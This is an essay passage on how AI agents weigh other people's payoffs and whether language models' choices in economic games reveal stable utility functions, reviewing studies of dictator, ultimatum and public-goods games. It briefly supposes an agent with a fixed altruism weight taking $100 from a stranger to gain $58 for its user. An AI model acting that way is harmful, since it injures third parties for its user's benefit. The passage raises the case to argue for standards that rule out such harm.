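Spite also distorts decisions when a machine serves several people. Suppose it divides money between Ann and Ben by maximising the sum of their utilities. Ben cares only about his own payoff, y, while Ann's utility is x − 0.2y, where x is her own payoff. The sum is x + 0.8y, so Ben's dollar counts as 80 cents because Ann dislikes him. If five people disliked him this much, his money would add nothing to the sum. Altruism also distorts the sum, by giving extra weight to people with many friends.

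One solution is to add up only people's preferences about their own welfare, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call welfare preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They point out that the usual mathematical argument for adding up utilities applies most naturally to these preferences.

A designer might prefer to keep the kindness and remove only the spite, but choices may not be enough to tell the two apart. Two people described earlier make identical choices, although one has altruism and guilt and the other has stronger altruism and some envy. Removing envy changes nothing for the first person but raises the share of weight the second puts on a richer person's payoff from 0.2 to 0.4, so the designer would get two different agents from the same behaviour.

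Designers can avoid this by choosing the weights themselves. Tennant and colleagues object that training on human feedback leaves a model's values implicit, whereas a stated reward can be inspected. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu suggest that a public body could debate how much weight an agent should give to envy, guilt or Kantian concerns, and require different weights for, say, setting prices and handling other people's money.

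The results for GPT-4o show that this is harder than it sounds. A label stating that the selfish agent had no guilt and no Kantian weight would have been wrong on both counts. Chen and colleagues propose testing agents in games before deployment, including versions of the games kept secret from developers, and testing them again after any significant change. Choosing well also requires knowing what a weight will do. A regulator who gave sellers a Kantian weight to keep prices down would not achieve that, even if the training worked perfectly.

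Designers can learn part of an agent's utility from behaviour and choose the rest. Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen agents used estimates of what each cook enjoyed, while the designers set the altruism weight. Yang and colleagues took a similar approach with pedestrians and vehicles. They built their principles from the differences between encounters that went well and ones that went badly, rather than from average behaviour. They chose the two players' combined score as the measure of how well an encounter went.

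### Standards in place of weights

Tan and colleagues think that matching preferences is the wrong goal. People build their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and change them as they learn and reflect. This is especially clear when people care about others. A parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent values, while someone may follow a custom only because it is convenient. A utility function can give weight to other people's utilities, but it doesn't show whether an influence on someone's preferences is a good one, and some preferences come from oppressive norms.

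They would treat preferences as evidence and train an AI system to meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A good assistant would learn what its user wants but also respect others. It might try to calm a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger, and might refuse a direct request to do harm.

This differs from choosing a better altruism weight, because under any fixed weight a large enough gain for the user can justify harming someone else. An agent with w = 0.57 would take $100 from a stranger to gain $58 for its user. A standard against taking other people's money would rule that out. Tennant and colleagues' rule against betraying a cooperator is a very small example of such a standard, and in their model it transferred to new games more reliably than the goal of maximising the total did.

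Tan and colleagues still accept reward functions for limited tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For broader systems, one worry is that people won't agree on the standards. Tan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few principles is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome, and that where actual agreement is missing, designers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept. But someone then has to work out what people would accept, and much of the evidence will again come from their behaviour, including spiteful behaviour.

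## Do language models' choices reveal a stable utility function?

Lu and colleagues measured guilt in GPT-4o before they trained it to have a particular utility function. Other researchers have fitted utility functions to many more models that nobody had trained to have one. A good fit could mean that a model has a stable preference and acts on it imperfectly, or the fitted numbers might only summarise how the model answers one kind of question.

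If the preference is stable, researchers should recover roughly the same weights when they reword the question or put the model in a game, and the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. If the weights only summarise the model's answers, they should predict further answers to the same kind of question very well but other behaviour poorly.

### Reading utility from output probabilities

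A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, then picks each with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), where temperature is a setting users can change. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the logit choice rule, with the scores as utilities.

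An analyst needs many choices to estimate a person's log-odds, but can read an open model's log-odds from a single answer. Suppose the $10 menu labels ($10, $0) as A and ($7, $7) as B, and the model's score for "B" is 1 higher than its score for "A". At a temperature of 1, the model will pick the equal split 73% of the time. The analyst can still learn only k(7w − 3) from one menu, so a second menu is needed, as before.

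Buchanan and Foster used this approach to measure attitudes to risk. They offered 12 models pairs of investments, each with an average return and a standard deviation (the typical size of its ups and downs), and made the models answer with one letter. For companies that hide the scores, they mostly sampled repeated answers instead. They fitted

utility = average return − c × (average return² + standard deviation²),

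with both quantities in per cent. All the models disliked risk, with c between 0.0031 and 0.0114. Take a choice between a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% and a 4% return with a standard deviation of 10%. The estimates imply that Qwen 3 (8B) would pick the riskier investment 73% of the time, and Ministral 3 only 40%.

Before trusting a utility function, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the choices were consistent enough to have one. Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk, and cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) were rare. But two other checks went badly:

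- When both options were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one letter. GPT-4o's score on this test corresponds to picking the same letter about 99.5% of the time.
- Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two changed the odds between those two. For Gemma 4, the typical change was roughly a factor of 15.

The logit rule should prevent the second failure, and the model follows it within each answer. But adding the third option also changes the prompt, so the model computes new scores for all the options.

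Buchanan and Foster corrected for the favoured letter by asking each question twice with the labels swapped. Suppose an investment is better by 1 and the letter A adds 2. The score gap in favour of A is then 3 when that investment is labelled A and 1 when it is labelled B. Half the difference between these gaps is 1, which is the investment's true advantage. This method works if the letter adds the same amount in every menu. After the correction, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' score gaps, so their preferences look very orderly within this one format.

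The method suits models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, its scores for A and B depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so an analyst has to sample many complete answers.

### Generosity that depends on the question

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to play a dictator game. Each model offered another player a share of a pot and kept the whole pot if that player refused. Most models offered about half, while Gemma 3 offered nothing.

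They then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula with the logit rule to every model except Gemma 3, whose answers never varied. They use α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the usual labels. For eight of the nine models, the estimates were between 1.5 and 3.7 for guilt and between 1.1 and 2.3 for envy. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, with a guilt estimate of only 0.17. For people, Nunnari and Pozzi found averages of 0.33 for guilt and 0.47 for envy.

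Fehr and Schmidt thought a guilt weight of even 1 implausible for people, but these offers can't show that the models' weights are so high. As the offer rises towards half, utility rises at a rate of 2 × guilt − 1. Beyond half, it falls at a rate of 1 + 2 × envy. The offers determine only the product of each rate and the precision k, which gives two numbers for three unknowns (guilt, envy and k). Cook and colleagues estimate guilt of 1.48, envy of 1.82 and k = 3.2 for the model Phi 4, but guilt of 0.71, no envy and k = 14.8 would predict the same offers.

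So we can learn very little from the envy estimates. The result for guilt is more robust, because if envy isn't negative, all eight models must have a guilt weight of at least about 0.7, which is still twice the human average.

Some of this guilt may come from models confusing the game with the better-known ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That would be a good reason in an ultimatum game, but here the model would have lost nothing if its offer were refused. Cook and colleagues found that models often referred to the research literature on such games.

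The offers also depended heavily on how the prompt described the situation. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6% of the pot when it was advising a player, 29% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and 51% when the prompt described players A and B and asked it to be A. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, both Llama 4 models offered nothing. Offering nothing in a currency trade is easy to defend, since people don't usually give money away when they trade either. The differences between the three versions of the plain game are harder to explain as a preference about money.

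Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found even larger shifts in the ultimatum game. Llama 3.3 (70B) offered about 92% of a $10 pot when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a person.

A stable preference could explain that. Money is useful to people but not to language models, so a model that cares about people might give away its own money but protect its user's. Such a model should also be more generous to people than to other AIs. DeepSeek's model was, by 27 percentage points, but Gemma 3 offered people 24 points less than it offered AIs, so this explanation doesn't work for every model.

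The models' patience was no more stable. Cook and colleagues had models look for work, receiving one wage offer a day, and inferred a discount factor from the lowest wage they accepted. Larger models usually had a clear minimum acceptable wage, but the implied daily discount factors averaged between about 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. Even for the same model and wording, they typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 as the wages and benefits changed. With a daily factor of 0.8, $100 in ten days is worth $11 today. Such steep discounting probably doesn't describe how these models value the future in general.

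One experiment suggests that a common internal mechanism affects behaviour in different settings. In the currency trade, Cook and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it was prompted to be rational with its activity when it was prompted to be fair. They then added the difference to its activity during the dictator game, which pushed offers towards zero or towards half, as intended. The models therefore seem to represent fairness similarly in both settings, though a model can represent fairness without giving it any particular weight.

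### A model of preferences and mistakes

If a model's weights change between tasks, the reason could be that it makes different mistakes in each. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Their Preference-Behavior Model starts with a utility function:

utility = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + g × environment.

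Here m is the weight on money, a is the partner's share of that weight, e is the dislike of inequality and g is the weight on the environment. A negative e means the chooser likes inequality. The absolute values of m, e and g add up to 1, which fixes the scale. Payoffs are in units of ten tokens. If e is zero, the altruism weight w is a / (1 − a), so a = 0.5 means valuing the partner's money as much as one's own. For two people's payoffs, this is Charness and Rabin's formula in different notation. The weight on the other person is a + e/m when the chooser is ahead and a − e/m when the chooser is behind.

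The second part has five parameters for how choices can depart from the best plan:

| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision (k) | How closely choices follow utility |
| Discount factor (γ) | How much later rounds count |
| Short planning (ω) | How often the chooser considers only the current round |
| Repetition (b) | A tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action |
| Lapses (ε) | How often the chooser picks at random |

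In each round there are 11 possible actions, from 0 to 10 tokens, and the probability of an action is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full plan) + ω × P(current round only)] + ε/11.

Both probabilities in the brackets follow the logit rule, with b added to the score of the previous action.

Abels and colleagues used three games of one to five rounds, each with an effect on the environment that doesn't change anyone's earnings:

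- In the public goods game, contributing a token costs the contributor part of it and benefits the partner. It may help or harm the environment.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose some or all of what they kept in a round if their joint contribution is too small.
- In the common-pool game, both players extract from a shared stock, which can collapse.

Playing the public goods game over several rounds can help distinguish selfishness from short-sightedness. Suppose that a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives the partner 0.9, and that the partner copies the model's previous action. In the last round, a model that ignores inequality and the environment should contribute only if a is above 0.31. In earlier rounds, even a selfish model should contribute, because it loses 0.4 now and gets 0.9 back in the next round, unless γ is below 0.44 or it ignores the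 next round. A model that contributes in every round except the last is therefore probably selfish but far-sighted.

The partner was a computer script, and the prompt disclosed its rule, which removes most of the confusion between kindness and optimism.

### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Three open models, Gemma 4 (31B), Muse Glimmer (30B) and Qwen 3.8 (27B), each played 500 scenarios of every game, 100 of them ten times each. They also completed 15 tests with 220 menus in total. Ten tests came from earlier research, including the plain choices that Bruhin and colleagues used in Zurich. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the tests and to each game.

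Without any instructions about what to value, all three models looked generous in the tests and selfish in the games. The partner's share a was about 0.5 in the tests and close to zero in every game. A model with a = 0.5 would choose ($7, $7) over ($10, $0) because the total is higher, while a model with a near zero would keep the $10. The environment also mattered less in the games than in the tests, and inequality hardly mattered in either.

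In the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, all three models earned more for themselves in every game than the weights from the tests predicted, so bad planning can't explain this gap. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept far more than predicted and left their partner with little.

The models may have had a reason to treat the two settings differently. Someone who learns that their partner follows a fixed rule may conclude that there is nobody to care about, whereas the tests describe a recipient who gets the money. A model with a stable concern for people could then be generous in the tests and selfish with the rule-following partner. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so their results can't rule this out.

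### Telling a model what to value

They also gave the models 24 personas, short descriptions of what to care about. For example, one persona cares only about its own money, and another cares equally about its own money, equality and the environment. Each description corresponds to a definite set of weights, except for one persona that cares about nothing. The table compares some of these target weights with the average estimates.

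| Weight | Target | From games | From tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality (e) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality (e) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money (m) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The models followed extreme instructions well, but in the games they behaved almost the same whether the instructed weight on money was a third or a half. The overall correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. These figures are high partly because many of the targets were extreme.

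One persona cared only about the environment, so its target for g was 1. The estimates were 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may still have followed the instruction there, because extracting less can both protect the stock and raise the player's own earnings. A player who cares only about the environment may therefore make similar choices to one who cares only about earnings.

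Cook and colleagues had much less success with personas that described a person's age, job and home town. These explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but under 6% for every other model. Instructing a model to hold particular values seems to work better than giving it a persona of this kind, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Predicting new choices and new games

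Abels and colleagues fitted their model to three quarters of the scenarios in each game and predicted choices in the rest. They scored the predictions on six measures, including how often the action the model rated most likely was the one chosen and how much probability the model gave to the actual choices. On all six measures in all three games, the full model predicted better than a version that kept the persona's target weights and fitted only the five behavioural parameters. So the departures from the instructions were systematic, not just noise in the estimates. A version that fitted the weights but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice also predicted worse than the full model.

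The next test used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. Three models and three games give 18 such transfers. The benchmark was a player with exactly the persona's target weights who almost never makes a mistake. The transferred parameters predicted the right action at least as often as this benchmark in 15 or more of the 18 transfers, and they always gave the actual choices more probability. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because a benchmark that puts almost all its probability on one action is penalised heavily whenever the model chooses another. The collective-risk game gave the best predictions for both other games, perhaps because it shares features with each.

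Estimates from one game also usually predicted the weights in another game better than estimates from the tests did, especially for money and the environment. This may not be evidence of a stable preference, because all the scored transfers used personas. Both games' prompts contained the same persona instructions, and a model that follows them each time will look consistent even if it has no stable preference of its own.

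Some of the consistency seems to go beyond the instructions. The inequality estimates from different games generally matched each other more closely than they matched the persona's target, so the models departed from their instructions in similar ways across games. Those departures could reflect the models' own preferences, or a flaw in the utility formula that distorts the estimates from every game in the same direction. The near-zero altruism without a persona is clearer evidence because it appeared in all three games with no instruction to produce it, but it comes from only three models.

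### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models try harder for outcomes they rank highly. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and enacting various policies. They fitted a utility to each outcome using a random utility model with normally distributed noise. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

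Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version of each prompt, this was an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it was from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which piece of writing was better without seeing the promise. The same procedure tested other changes to the prompt:

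| Change to the prompt | How often its writing won | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 cases |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | – |

Each case is one model on one task. The 95% interval for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit from a preferred outcome was small. The results for the appeal for effort show that the models could have done better and that the judges would have noticed.

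This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the fitted utilities as goals. But the models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, or they may have thought they should write equally well for any decent cause. A conscientious surgeon might prefer some patients to others and still operate on all of them with the same care. Consequences did matter in the last row, where models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may come from safety training rather than the model's own ranking.

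Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which charities the models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did their work. A fitted utility may therefore predict a model's choices in some new settings but not how well it works.

### Which reading fits better?

Both readings predict the 94.4% accuracy and the close fit that Buchanan and Foster found for investments, so neither result favours one reading over the other. The failed incentives and the gap between tests and games support the summary reading. The consistent selfishness across the three games fits it less well, unless all three count as one kind of question.

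A defender of stable preferences could say that models' preferences depend on more than these formulas include, such as whether the money belongs to a user, whether the other player is real, or whether the situation is a competition. This is plausible, since people's choices depend on such things too. In List's dictator games, for example, people gave much less when they could also take money. But an analyst who adds another weight for each new wording can explain any result, and the utility function then becomes just a list of answers.

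To avoid this, the analyst could fix the extra terms before looking at the new behaviour. Suppose that models are selfish in games because they think there is no real partner. Telling them that a real person will receive the partner's tokens should then raise the partner's share a in all three games, from about zero towards the 0.5 seen in the tests. If a stays near zero, or rises in only one game, the summary reading becomes more plausible.

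A second experiment could remove the personas, repeat the transfers between games, and test whether a model's own weights predict its choices better than another model's weights do. They should under the stable reading, at least when the models differ enough, but under the summary reading they should have little advantage once the game changes. Abels and colleagues' three models may be too alike for this test, since all of them showed almost no altruism in the games, so it would need a more varied group.
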